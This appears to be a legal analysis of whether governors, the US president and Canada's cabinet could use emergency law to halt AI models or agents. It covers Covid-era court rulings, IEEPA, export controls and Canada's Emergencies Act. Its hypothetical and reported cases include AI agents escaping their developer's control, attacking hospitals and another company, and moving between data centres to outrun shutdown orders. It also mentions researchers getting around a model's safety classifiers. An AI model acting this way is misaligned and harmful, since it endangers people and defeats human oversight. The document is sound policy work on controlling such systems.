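Pennsylvania's highest court ruled on the first argument early in the pandemic. Governor Tom Wolf had closed the premises of every business that he did not consider "life-sustaining". A golf course, an estate agent and the campaign committee of Danny DeVito, a candidate for the state legislature, challenged the closures, arguing that a pandemic was not a "disaster" under the state's Emergency Code. In *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court (2020) ruled against them 20 days after they applied. Holland & Knight's *Pennsylvania High Court Ruling May Have Far-Reaching Impact on COVID-19 Disputes* (2020) reports that the court held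 the pandemic was a natural disaster "by all definitions".

The Pennsylvania code also covers man-made disasters, the category that would best fit an AI attack. A governor would not have to argue, as Wolf did, that the code covers natural disasters beyond the examples the legislature listed.

The court split 4–3, according to Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Upholds Business Closure Order*, but the three justices in the minority also accepted that the pandemic could be a disaster emergency. Crowell & Moring's *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Affirms Governor's Power to Issue COVID-19 Executive Order* explains that they would have declined to take the case until the parties had built a factual record, as a check on arbitrary closures. This objection would carry more weight against an AI order. The pandemic was obvious, but a judge might need several days of expert evidence to decide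 whether a particular model was behind an attack.

The business owners also wanted compensation. The court found that the order had not taken their property because it was only temporary, according to HarrisMartin's *Pa. High Court Refuses to Invalidate Governor's COVID-19 Shut-Down Order* (2020). A governor could use the same reasoning to defend a three-week halt to a training run, but not an order to delete every copy of a model's weights.

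The courts disagreed on the second argument. Michigan had two emergency statutes. A 1976 Act ended an emergency after 28 days unless the legislature extended it, while a 1945 Act let an emergency continue until the governor declared it over. When the legislature refused to extend the Covid emergency past 30 April 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer declared it again under the 1976 Act and kept relying on the 1945 Act.

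The Michigan Supreme Court rejected both moves in *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court* (2020). All seven justices agreed that the governor had no power under the 1976 Act after 30 April. By 4–3, the court also struck down the 1945 Act as an unlawful transfer of legislative power. According to the leading opinion, the broader a delegated power is, and the longer it can last, the more precise the legislature's instructions must be. The 1945 Act let the governor issue orders on almost any subject for an unlimited time, and the main limits were that the orders be "reasonable" and "necessary". The dissenters replied that these standards were as precise as the subject allowed, since nobody can list in advance what every emergency will require.

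California's statute looks vulnerable to the same objection, since it gives the governor all of the state's police power without a fixed end date or express standards, but California courts have upheld it twice. In the first case, the Court of Appeal's *Newsom v. Superior Court of Sutter County* (2021), usually known as *Gallagher*, two legislators challenged an order on postal voting, not business closures. The trial judge barred the governor from making or changing any statute law by emergency order. The appeal court reversed that ruling because the police power is essentially the power to legislate.

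On delegation, the *Gallagher* court distinguished the Michigan case mainly because California's legislature can end an emergency itself. The court also cited *Beshear v. Acree*, in which Kentucky's Supreme Court upheld its governor's Covid orders. Kentucky's law required written orders and public notice, and it let the legislature decide that an emergency was over if the governor did not.

The California precedent for closing businesses is *Ghost Golf*. A mini-golf company and a Mexican restaurant challenged a system that restricted indoor businesses according to a colour assigned to each county. The state had dropped the system by the time the California Court of Appeal ruled, but the court decided the case anyway because the same question could arise in "any type of emergency". It followed *Gallagher* and upheld the governor's power. The plaintiffs objected that a governor could proclaim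 a new emergency after the legislature ended the first, but the court answered that the legislature could immediately end the new one too.

The legislature's power to end an emergency is not a very reassuring check on a governor. Legislators from the governor's own party may not want a public fight in the middle of a crisis, and California's legislature never voted to end the Covid emergency. The trial judge in *Gallagher* called this check "not a realistic or effective manner" of addressing an unconstitutional use of emergency power. Still, California law is fairly settled for a governor facing Case A, unless the state's Supreme Court disagrees with the appeal courts.

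### What the 2020 orders left open

None of these cases involved an order to turn off a computer, which is the more serious difficulty. Wolf's order closed physical premises, and the Pennsylvania Supreme Court noted that it still permitted "virtual operations" such as online business and working from home. His staff largely followed the federal cyber security agency's list of critical infrastructure, and that list treated data centre operators as essential workers. A governor who copied the 2020 order word for word would send an AI company's employees home but leave its models running.

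In California, the police power covers what machines do as well as who may enter a building, so whether an order stops an AI company's computers or only closes its offices depends mainly on how it is worded. The distinction could matter more in states whose statutes list particular powers, such as controlling who enters a disaster area.

A second difference is that the 2020 orders applied to whole categories of business, while an order in Case A would probably name one company. American courts usually expect the government to give a company a hearing before acting on facts specific to that company, but the hearing can come afterwards if the danger is urgent. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that Chicago could seize and destroy rotten poultry from a cold-storage warehouse and let the owner sue afterwards. A governor could make a similar argument about a data centre in the first hours of an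 attack, though the argument would weaken as the days passed.

### Shorter limits since 2021

Many legislators concluded from the pandemic that governors had kept emergency powers for too long. The largest changes to those powers came in states where a governor and a legislature of different parties had fought over closures in 2020. Pennsylvania's voters approved their state's changes by constitutional amendment in May 2021. In Ohio, though, the legislature passed its law by overriding the veto of a governor from its own party.

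| State | Time limit in spring 2020 | Time limit after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 90 days, and the governor could renew it | 21 days, and only the legislature can extend it |
| Kentucky | No fixed limit | 30 days for orders restricting in-person business, unless the legislature extends them |
| Ohio | No fixed limit | 90 days; the legislature can end the emergency after 30 days or extend it by up to 60 days at a time |
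| Michigan | 28 days under the 1976 Act; none under the 1945 Act | 28 days, unless the legislature extends it |
| California | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

Kentucky also stopped its governor from declaring a new emergency on substantially the same facts without the legislature's approval. The 30-day limit covers restrictions on the in-person functioning of businesses, so an order that shut down servers but let employees keep working in the office might fall outside it. But the legislators were thinking about restaurants, and a court might not read the limit so literally.

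These limits would do little harm in Case A, since 21 days should be long enough to remove AI agents from a data centre. They matter much more for the two-year pause in Case C, which would now need the legislature's continuing support in most of these states. *Bill Proposes Term Limit on States of Emergency*, from California Corporate & Securities Law, describes a similar bill considered in California, AB 69, which would have ended every emergency after 60 days unless the legislature extended it. Section 8629 remains as it was in 1970.

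### How governors have responded to cyber attacks

Governors have used emergency powers several times in response to cyber attacks, but to bring in help rather than to close businesses as they did in 2020. In March 2018 Colorado's governor declared an emergency after ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, disabled computers at the state's transport department. The declaration helped the state bring in the National Guard and pay for the recovery. In July 2019 Louisiana's governor declared an emergency after cyber attacks on three school districts, so that state police, technology staff and the National Guard could help them.

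In May 2021 the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the East Coast's fuel, shut it down because of a ransomware attack. The governors of North Carolina, Virginia and Georgia declared emergencies and relaxed rules so that lorries could carry more fuel. When a cyberattack disrupted the city of St Paul in July 2025, Minnesota's governor sent National Guard cyber specialists.

None of these orders closed a private firm. Colonial, the only company in the group that stopped operating, chose to do so. Governors were helping the victims of attackers who were out of reach, so there was usually nothing in the state to shut down. Case A is different because the agents are running in a building that state officers can physically reach.

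The declarations show that governors and their lawyers accept a computer attack as an emergency. Several legislatures have expressly included cyber incidents in their emergency statutes. *Examples of States that Expressly Include and Define Cyber Incidents* (Greenberg, 2022) lists California, Utah and Virginia among them.

### Case A in Santa Clara

Suppose investigators trace the agents in Case A to a data centre in Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, while hospitals in several counties are turning away ambulances. The governor could find that the attack was beyond the control of any one county, sign a proclamation and issue the first order within the hour. The state needs neither the legislature's approval nor regional coordinators. The order would have to apply to an area the governor designates, which could be the whole state in case the agents moved.

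As in Slough, a sensible order would target the agents' accounts and traffic first, and cut power only if that failed. The governor controls all state agencies during an emergency, so he or she could send state police and technical staff to the site together.

California has a practical advantage in spotting such an attack. Under a 2025 state law, SB 53, large AI developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to a state of emergency. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. But 24 hours is a long time in Case A, and developers can't report incidents they don't know they have caused. In July 2026, OpenAI took four days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

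The company could challenge the emergency proclamation in court. *Ghost Golf* cites a 2008 case to show that judges can review whether a governor properly proclaimed an emergency. The prison officers' union challenged the emergency Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger had proclaimed over prison overcrowding, and the Court of Appeal sided with him. If a problem that had built up over years could count as an emergency, an attack shutting down hospitals that morning should easily count. The governor would probably win on the facts of Case A, provided the computers were in California.

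### When the computers are in Texas

AI companies with offices in San Francisco have some of their largest training clusters in states with cheaper land and power. OpenAI's best-known site, for example, is in Abilene, Texas. California's governor could order executives in San Francisco to stop a training run in Abilene, and they might comply. If they refused, California officers could not enter the Abilene building.

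The governor of Texas could close an AI company this way. Section 418.004 of the Texas Government Code defines a disaster as the "occurrence or imminent threat" of widespread or severe harm from any natural or man-made cause, and it lists a "cybersecurity event" as an example. A disaster declaration lasts 30 days, and the governor can keep renewing it. The governor's orders have the force of law.

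A bill in the Texas Legislature provided for the governor to order a state department to "disconnect a computer network from the Internet" during a cybersecurity event. But the bill amends a section on the networks of state agencies and other bodies that use the department's security services. It would not cover a private AI cluster, so a governor would have to rely on general emergency powers and persuade a court that they apply to one.

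New York's definition of a disaster also mentions a "cyber event", but its governor has less power, because the standing emergency law mainly lets the governor suspend other laws. In March 2020, the legislature responded to Covid by letting the governor issue any directive necessary to cope with a disaster, and Governor Andrew Cuomo used this power to close businesses. The legislature took it back a year later. A governor could still suspend rules that hindered the response to an AI attack, but would have a much weaker basis for ordering a company to stop.

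### Could Washington overrule the governor?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. Congress can pre-empt state law expressly, or by passing a law that people cannot obey without breaking the state one. Federal law overrides a governor's conflicting order in the same way, even in an emergency.

The Trump administration opposes most state regulation of AI. In December 2025 the President signed an executive order that told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't pre-empt state law without a statute to support it, and Congress has been reluctant to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Perez found that Congress had enacted no federal regime for stopping AI, which also helps a governor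 because a state order would have no federal halt procedure to conflict with.

A governor's order would be more vulnerable if it interfered with the federal government's own work, because states may not regulate federal operations directly. If the Santa Clara data centre also ran systems for the armed forces, the Justice Department could ask a federal judge to block the order the same day. If a federal statute allowed it, federal officials could also direct the company to keep a service running, and that would override the governor's order. A governor could reduce this risk by exempting federal systems, at least those the agents aren't using.

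In Case A, Washington would have little reason to defend AI agents that were attacking hospitals, and would more likely want to take charge of the response. A governor is more likely to clash with Washington in Cases B and C, where the governor might want to stop work that the federal government considers a national priority.

### Can one state withdraw a model everywhere?

The Constitution also gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred from this that a state may not burden that trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. Under a test from 1970, a state measure that treats local and outside companies alike is lawful unless its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with the local benefit.

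AI companies would probably rely on this rule, because a single model may serve customers in all fifty states. Their argument became harder to make in 2023, when the US Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures. Nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states, so farmers in Iowa and elsewhere had to change their methods or lose the California market. The Court refused to strike down the law merely because it had large effects outside California.

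How a governor worded the order would matter a great deal. An order to block access for users in California would be the easiest to defend, but it would do little against agents already attacking hospitals. Switching off the data centre in Santa Clara might interrupt service for customers in Ohio, but the computers and some of the victims are in California, and a judge would weigh a few days of lost service against people's lives.

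An order to stop running the model anywhere in the country would be much weaker. Section 8627 lets the governor use the police power only "within the area designated", so the company could argue that the order exceeded the statute, in addition to any constitutional objection. If copies of the agents were running in California, Texas and Virginia, the safest legal course would be for each state's governor to act under that state's own statute. The agents could move between the sites much faster than the governors could coordinate their orders.

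## Could the US president stop AI under general emergency law?

The president probably has no emergency power to stop an American company from training a model in the United States. The federal government lacks the states' police power, and the emergency laws Congress has passed are mostly about foreign threats, communications or disaster aid. When the Trump administration acted against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export-control law instead. An emergency order from the president would apply in every state, so AI agents could not escape it by moving from California to Texas.

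### What a declaration does

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare a national emergency without defining the term. The declaration alone gives the president no power over companies. The U.S. Code's *Declaration of national emergency by Executive order* requires the president to specify which provisions of other statutes he intends to use before using them, either in the declaration or in a published executive order. There are more than a hundred of these provisions, on subjects such as military construction, shipping and public health. Congress wrote none of them to stop AI, so government lawyers would have to find one that could be used for that purpose.

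The president must send the declaration to Congress and report every six months on the emergency's costs. An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and some have lasted for decades. Until 1985 Congress could end one by concurrent resolution, as California's legislature still can. Congress now needs a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so in practice ending an emergency against the president's wishes takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

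### IEEPA and foreign threats

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the most promising of these statutes for a halt order. It lets the president "prohibit" or "nullify" a wide range of dealings in property, and presidents have used it mainly for economic sanctions. It is hard to use at home because the threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and the president's orders must concern property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

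In Case A, the agents run in a data centre in Virginia and have no foreign sponsor, so they would fail the first condition. If investigators found that a foreign intelligence service had rented the servers, the president could use IEEPA to order the data centre to cut that customer off. A national emergency over malicious cyber activity from abroad has been in force since 2015, and presidents have used it to sanction foreign hackers. But IEEPA requires a new declaration for each new threat, so the president couldn't extend that emergency to domestic agents.

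Case B is harder still, because the company, the model and the danger may all be American. The government could point out that foreigners own some of the company's shares. Courts have read "any interest" in property broadly. In 2002, a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of a charity incorporated in Illinois because foreigners could benefit from them. Foreign shareholders might satisfy the second condition, but they don't make the danger foreign.

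The government would do better to argue that foreign spies might steal the model. This would support an order against transferring the model's weights abroad. IEEPA also covers payments that involve a foreign interest, according to the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, so the president might be able to block foreign investment in the company. To stop the training itself, the government would have to argue that the only safe way to prevent theft was to stop the company from finishing the model. A judge might well ask why better security wouldn't be enough.

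IEEPA also exempts the import and export of "information or informational materials". Great Lakes Customs Law's *Trump Tariff Exemption* quotes the statute's examples, which include films, photographs, compact disks and news wire feeds. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. An AI company could argue that a model's answers, and perhaps its weights, are also information. The exemption would be less useful against an order to stop training, since training a model in the United States involves no import or export.

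### What the tariff ruling means for a halt order

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* is the best guide to how courts would now read IEEPA. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and relied on IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation to put tariffs on goods from almost every country. In February 2026 the Court held 6–3 that this power does not include tariffs.

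Part of the majority's reasoning would help a president who wanted to halt AI. The majority treated a tariff as a tax, which is different in kind from a command or a prohibition. A halt order is a prohibition, and IEEPA expressly mentions prohibitions. The dissent, quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, noted that nobody in the case disputed the president's power to embargo all imports from a country. The president's power to block a foreign adversary's AI system is therefore probably as strong as before the ruling.

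An American company training a model in Texas is in a much better position. According to the majority, IEEPA's verbs describe ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". The company may sell its model abroad later, but during training it mostly uses its own computers in the United States.

Three of the six justices in the majority, including Chief Justice John Roberts, also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear authorisation from Congress before it can claim a power of great economic and political significance. They rejected the government's argument that emergency statutes should be exempt, and Roberts quoted a 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case, so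 the major questions reasoning is not a holding of the Court.

However, more justices could apply the doctrine to a domestic halt order than applied it to the tariffs. Majorities of the Court had previously applied it to a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people and to the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt, which the government had defended under an emergency statute. The three dissenters in the tariff case had supported the doctrine before. Their main dissent would have made an exception for foreign affairs, but that exception would not obviously cover a training run in Texas. The three liberal justices might be the most open to a narrow halt order. All three dissented in the student-debt case, and Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan also dissented in the vaccine case, where they read a broad workplace-safety statute generously.

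In the tariff case, Roberts gave weight to the size of the claimed power and to the fact that no president had used IEEPA this way in half a century. Both factors would count against Case C, because it would stop a large industry for two years under a law that presidents have used for sanctions. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, had already concluded that Congress would need to pass new legislation before an agency could require approval for AI models, though they thought emergency law might allow restrictions in a true emergency. They also expect companies to raise free-speech objections. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably accept an approval scheme with proper procedural safeguards. An order written overnight would have fewer safeguards than such a scheme.

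A halt order could still achieve its purpose before a court struck it down. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that lower courts ruled against the tariffs but suspended their own decisions, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled, about a year after the first tariffs. If courts treated a halt order the same way, a company could win its case long after abandoning a training run meant to last a few months. But a judge might be quicker to block an order that shut down a company's main project, because money can't easily make up for losing a year to competitors.

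### Section 706 and the Stafford Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, headed "War powers of President" in the U.S. Code, includes one power that also applies in peacetime. If the president proclaims that there is a war, a disaster or another national emergency, he may close radio stations and remove their equipment. He may close facilities for wire communication only if there is a war or a threat of war involving the United States.

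The broad trigger doesn't cover cable, which data centres mostly use to communicate, so it would be of limited use to a president facing Case A. It does cover some devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, as computers do, but only those suitable for use as navigational aids beyond five miles. The president could close satellite links or mobile networks that the agents were using, but this might also cut off hospitals.

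In one opinion, the U.S. Department of Justice interpreted the radio power to include the lesser power to stop particular messages that threaten national security. Under this reading, the president could issue a narrower order that blocked the agents' traffic but left the rest of the network running.

Congress added the wire power in January 1942, a few weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to a congressional report on the bill, the president had held a similar power during the First World War, but it was no longer in force. If agents working for a hostile state were attacking American hospitals, the president could plausibly proclaim a threat of war and have the data centre's connections closed. Closing them should stop the attack, but not necessarily a training run, because the chips could keep working on data already in the building. It is also doubtful whether a "facility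 or station for wire communication" includes chips that do calculations but send nothing to the outside world. The maximum fine for a company that disobeys is normally $5,000.

The Stafford Act is the main federal law on disaster relief. Its definition of an emergency covers any occasion when the president decides that states need federal help, so the attack in Case A would probably qualify. Trump used the Act in March 2020 to declare a nationwide emergency over Covid. A declaration lets the president direct federal agencies to support state and local governments with money, equipment, staff and technical advice. Hospitals whose computers had failed might get a lot of help. But the Act gives the president no general power to issue orders to private companies, and it would not let him stop the company whose agents were attacking those hospitals.

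### Acting without a statute

A president who found no suitable statute might claim that the Constitution gave him the power. President Harry Truman tried this in April 1952, during the Korean War, when a strike threatened to stop steel production. He ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the authority he needed.

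Courts today mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. Jackson thought the president's power was strongest when he acted with Congress's approval and weakest when he acted against its wishes. When Congress had said nothing, his power might depend on the circumstances. Truman's order fell into the weakest category because in 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

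Congress has mostly been silent on AI. That gives the president his best argument in Case A, where he could say that he was repelling a sudden attack and could not wait for Congress to vote. A judge might accept this for a few days, especially if a foreign state was behind the attack. An independent constitutional power would be much harder to defend in Case B, because the government would have months to ask Congress for a law. The company might also point to the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026. Failing to pass a bill is weaker evidence of what Congress wants than the 1947 vote, but the bill's introduction would at least suggest that some members thought the president lacked the power.

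### The June 2026 directive

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14,409, which set up a voluntary system for AI companies to work with the government on releasing frontier models. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. According to Perez, it was the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The public version used classifiers to screen users' requests and send those about cyber security, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

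An American company then warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around these safeguards, according to press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees.

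The letter arrived at 5:21pm Washington time, and Axios reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to act. The company couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available. The letter was in effect a halt order for the two models, although it did not require Anthropic to cut off American users.

The government never published the letter. Perez describes its legal basis as unstated, but Mayer Brown identifies two grounds in it. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Kim (2026) writes in *U.S. Imposes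 Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* that Reuters also obtained the letter and reported the concern about military intelligence services.

The government didn't publish the technical evidence either. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, and that companies would have to stop releasing new frontier models if a narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall.

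Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders cannot check its account because the government did not publish its evidence. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statute to require a fair and open process for doing so.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions. The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026), and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the bypass technique. This suggests that the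 bypass was real and could be fixed, but doesn't show whether it was dangerous enough to justify the order.

The legal basis was open to serious doubt. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the letter an unprecedented use of export-control law. Mayer Brown explains that the Commerce Department said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Fable's customers sent requests to Anthropic's servers and received answers, but not a copy of the model. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department had none. The letter also used a regulation about particular countries to restrict foreigners from every country.

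A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside. The directive lasted 18 days, which left the courts little time to consider these objections.

### Why the government used export control

The Commerce Department did not need an emergency to use its export-control powers against Anthropic, because Congress had made them permanent eight years earlier in the 2018 Act. The previous export-control statute had lapsed in 2001, and for the next 17 years presidents kept most of the controls in force by declaring an emergency under IEEPA and renewing it annually.

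Export control also had practical advantages. The department already had licensing officials, and it could send a letter to one company without publishing a general rule. The 2018 Act excludes most of the usual grounds for challenging an agency's decision in court. Deliberate violations can lead to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, much heavier penalties than those in section 706.

The British government made a similar choice in 2020, when it used a 1984 public health Act instead of the Civil Contingencies Act. In both cases a sectoral law gave ministers or officials powers they could use immediately, so they had little reason to test a general emergency law. The American example is more troubling because the sectoral law fitted so badly. The British Act was clearly meant for epidemics, whereas the Commerce Department had to treat a question typed into a website as an export.

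The choice also affected how much the public learned. To use IEEPA, the president would have had to declare an emergency, publish the powers he was using and notify Congress, whereas the Commerce Department could act by private letter. Governments may find it easier still to ask a company to cooperate. In the same month, OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Perez reports that the company complied under protest and that the government relied on voluntary agreements.

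Export control would be of limited use in Case B, because training a model in the United States is not an export. The government could bar foreign employees from working on it, as the June letter did for Anthropic's finished models, and this might badly disrupt a company with many foreign researchers. But American staff could continue the training run. Even for deployed models, the June letter stopped access for everyone only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. A company that checked its customers' nationality in advance could comply with the same letter and keep its model running for Americans.

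## What does Canada's use of its Emergencies Act in 2022 show?

Canada has used its general emergency law once, for nine days in February 2022, and two courts have since ruled that the government acted unlawfully. The rulings are about lorry blockades and bank accounts, but a company challenging an order to halt its AI work would raise many of the same issues: whether there was an emergency, whether ordinary law would have been enough, and whether the order went further than necessary.

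The Government of Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) would be awkward to use against AI. It replaced the War Measures Act, which had given the cabinet almost unlimited power. To avoid granting such broad power again, Parliament divided emergencies into four types and gave the cabinet different powers in each. In Case A, the conditions for declaring an emergency mostly fit least well for the types that provide the most useful powers.

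### Four types of emergency

All four types must meet the definition of a national emergency in section 3. This is an "urgent and critical situation of a temporary nature" that either seriously endangers Canadians' lives, health or safety and is too much for a province to handle, or seriously threatens the government's ability to preserve the country's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity.

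The definition ends with a last-resort test, which requires that the situation "cannot be effectively dealt with under any other law of Canada". This is stricter than the British test, which ministers can pass if existing law "might be insufficiently effective". The Canadian cabinet needs reasonable grounds to believe that other laws will not work.

| Type | Trigger | Most useful powers for a halt | First period |
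|---|---|---|---|
| Public welfare | Real or imminent natural disaster, disease, accident or pollution | Requisition property; regulate the supply of essential goods, services and resources | 90 days |
| Public order | Threats to the security of Canada, as defined in the intelligence service's own statute | Prohibit the use of specified property; take control of public utilities and services | 30 days |
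| International | Intimidation, coercion, or serious force or violence, in an emergency involving Canada and another country | Control any specified industry, including its equipment and facilities | 60 days |
| War | Real or imminent armed conflict involving Canada or an ally | Any order that is necessary or advisable, except conscription | 120 days |

The cabinet can renew each type of emergency repeatedly, each time for no longer than the first period. Either House of Parliament can end an emergency by voting against the original declaration or a renewal.

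### Which type fits Case A?

Suppose the agents are running in a data centre outside Toronto, and hospitals and card payments are failing in Ontario and Quebec. If the developer had lost control of the agents during a test, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack, this could reasonably be called an "accident", and the cabinet could declare a public welfare emergency. The word would fit badly if a criminal had released the agents on purpose. The rest of the trigger is easy to meet, because it includes a "breakdown in the flow of essential goods, services or resources".

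The public welfare powers include no general power to prohibit an activity, so the cabinet couldn't simply ban people from running the model. It could requisition the servers and switch them off. It might also be able to direct the operator's engineers to help, for reasonable pay, if disconnecting the machines counted as an essential service. A bolder argument is that electricity is an essential resource, which would let the cabinet regulate its distribution and cut off the building's supply.

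The missing power is therefore a smaller obstacle in Case A than it first appears. It would matter far more in Case C, where the cabinet would have to requisition data centres across the country to stop companies from training models in them.

In a public order emergency, the cabinet could act more directly by prohibiting anyone from using the servers. But it can declare such an emergency only in response to a threat as defined in the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) Act. That definition covers espionage, sabotage, harmful foreign-influenced activity, attempts to overthrow the government, and serious violence for a political, religious or ideological objective.

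The part about violence would not cover agents with no political or similar objective, and Britain's definition of terrorism probably wouldn't either. This would be true even if making critical infrastructure unusable can be serious violence against property, an issue in the litigation over 2022 that Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) discusses. The government would have a better argument that the agents were committing sabotage, which doesn't require such an objective. However, sabotage normally means deliberate damage, and a court might doubt that software can commit it when nobody told it to. If a hostile state had sent the agents, the government would have little trouble meeting this trigger.

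An international emergency is the only type short of war that lets the cabinet control a whole industry. Its trigger doesn't expressly require the other country to be the aggressor. If the agents had also locked the records of American hospitals and were demanding payment, the government could try to describe this as coercion involving two countries. That would stretch a provision apparently written with hostile states in mind. The cabinet may not use these powers to censor or control the communication of information. A company could cite this restriction if the government withdrew a chatbot, but it would be a weak defence if the company's agents were breaking into hospital systems.

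The cabinet could order almost anything in a war emergency, but an attack by agents without state backing is very unlikely to count as an armed conflict. A public welfare emergency looks like the safest choice for Case A, with the cabinet using requisition in place of a prohibition.

Provincial governments can make the Act harder to use. If the effects of a public welfare emergency are mainly in one province, the federal cabinet can't declare it until that province's government says the emergency is beyond its capacity or authority. A similar rule applies to a public order emergency confined to one province. For both types, if the emergency doesn't affect the whole country, the declaration must name the affected area, and orders apply only there.

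This makes sense for a flood, because the damage happens where the water is. But if all the failing hospitals were in Quebec and the servers were in Ontario, the federal government might have no power over the servers. It would have to argue that the emergency's effects extended to Ontario because the agents were running there.

Ontario might not need federal help. Its own emergency statute lets the provincial government close business premises, as it did during the pandemic. If Ontario could close the data centre that morning, a court might find that the emergency did not exceed the province's authority. The federal government would have a better case if the agents were moving between provinces faster than the provinces could coordinate.

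### Nine days in February 2022

The Canadian government declared a public order emergency in 2022 in response to a protest that began over a vaccination rule for lorry drivers crossing the US border. According to the Federal Court of Appeal's judgment in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), the "Freedom Convoy" reached Ottawa on 28 January and blocked the city centre. Other protesters blocked border crossings, including the country's busiest, the Ambassador Bridge in Windsor, Ontario.

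Police had made progress at the border before the government used the Act. An Ontario court granted an injunction against the Ambassador Bridge blockade on 11 February, and police cleared it two days later. By 14 February traffic was also moving again at two other Ontario crossings. But in Ottawa about 500 lorries and other vehicles remained, and the city's police chief had said there might not be a "policing solution".

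The cabinet met on 13 February and left the decision to the Prime Minister, Justin Trudeau. The government declared the emergency the next day and issued two sets of rules on 15 February. The Emergency Measures Regulations banned assemblies likely to breach the peace by seriously disrupting trade or movement, interfering with critical infrastructure or supporting serious violence. They also banned travelling to these assemblies or supplying them with money or goods. Officials could require tow-truck operators to remove lorries for reasonable pay.

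The Emergency Economic Measures Order required banks, insurers, crowdfunding platforms and other financial firms to freeze the accounts of anyone directly or indirectly involved in the banned activities. They also had to check their customers for such people and report what they found to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force, or to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). The RCMP gave financial institutions information on about 57 people and entities, and the institutions froze about 257 accounts.

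Between 17 and 21 February, police arrested 196 people in Ottawa and removed 115 vehicles. The House of Commons confirmed the emergency on 21 February, and the government ended it two days later, before the Senate voted.

Of these measures, the account freezes are the most similar to a halt order. The government needed private firms to find particular customers and cut them off, because only the firms had the records and the technical means. In Case A, a government would need a cloud company to do much the same with the accounts running the agents. The banks acted within days, which is encouraging for anyone designing a halt. It is hard to tell how much the freezes helped end the protest, because a large police operation was going on at the same time.

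### Why the inquiry and the courts disagreed

The Act requires the government to set up an inquiry within 60 days of an emergency ending. Justice Paul Rouleau led the Public Order Emergency Commission, the inquiry into the 2022 emergency, and heard from Trudeau and eight other ministers. His February 2023 report concluded that the government had met the threshold for using the Act. He did not find the factual basis overwhelming, and accepted that reasonable people could disagree with him.

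Western Standard's *Ottawa appeals Emergencies Act decision to Supreme Court of Canada* reports that the inquiry cited problems with policing and with coordination between levels of government. Rouleau thought these failures had helped turn a protest into an emergency. Police had legal powers they could have used, but he accepted that the cabinet had reason to believe those powers were not working.

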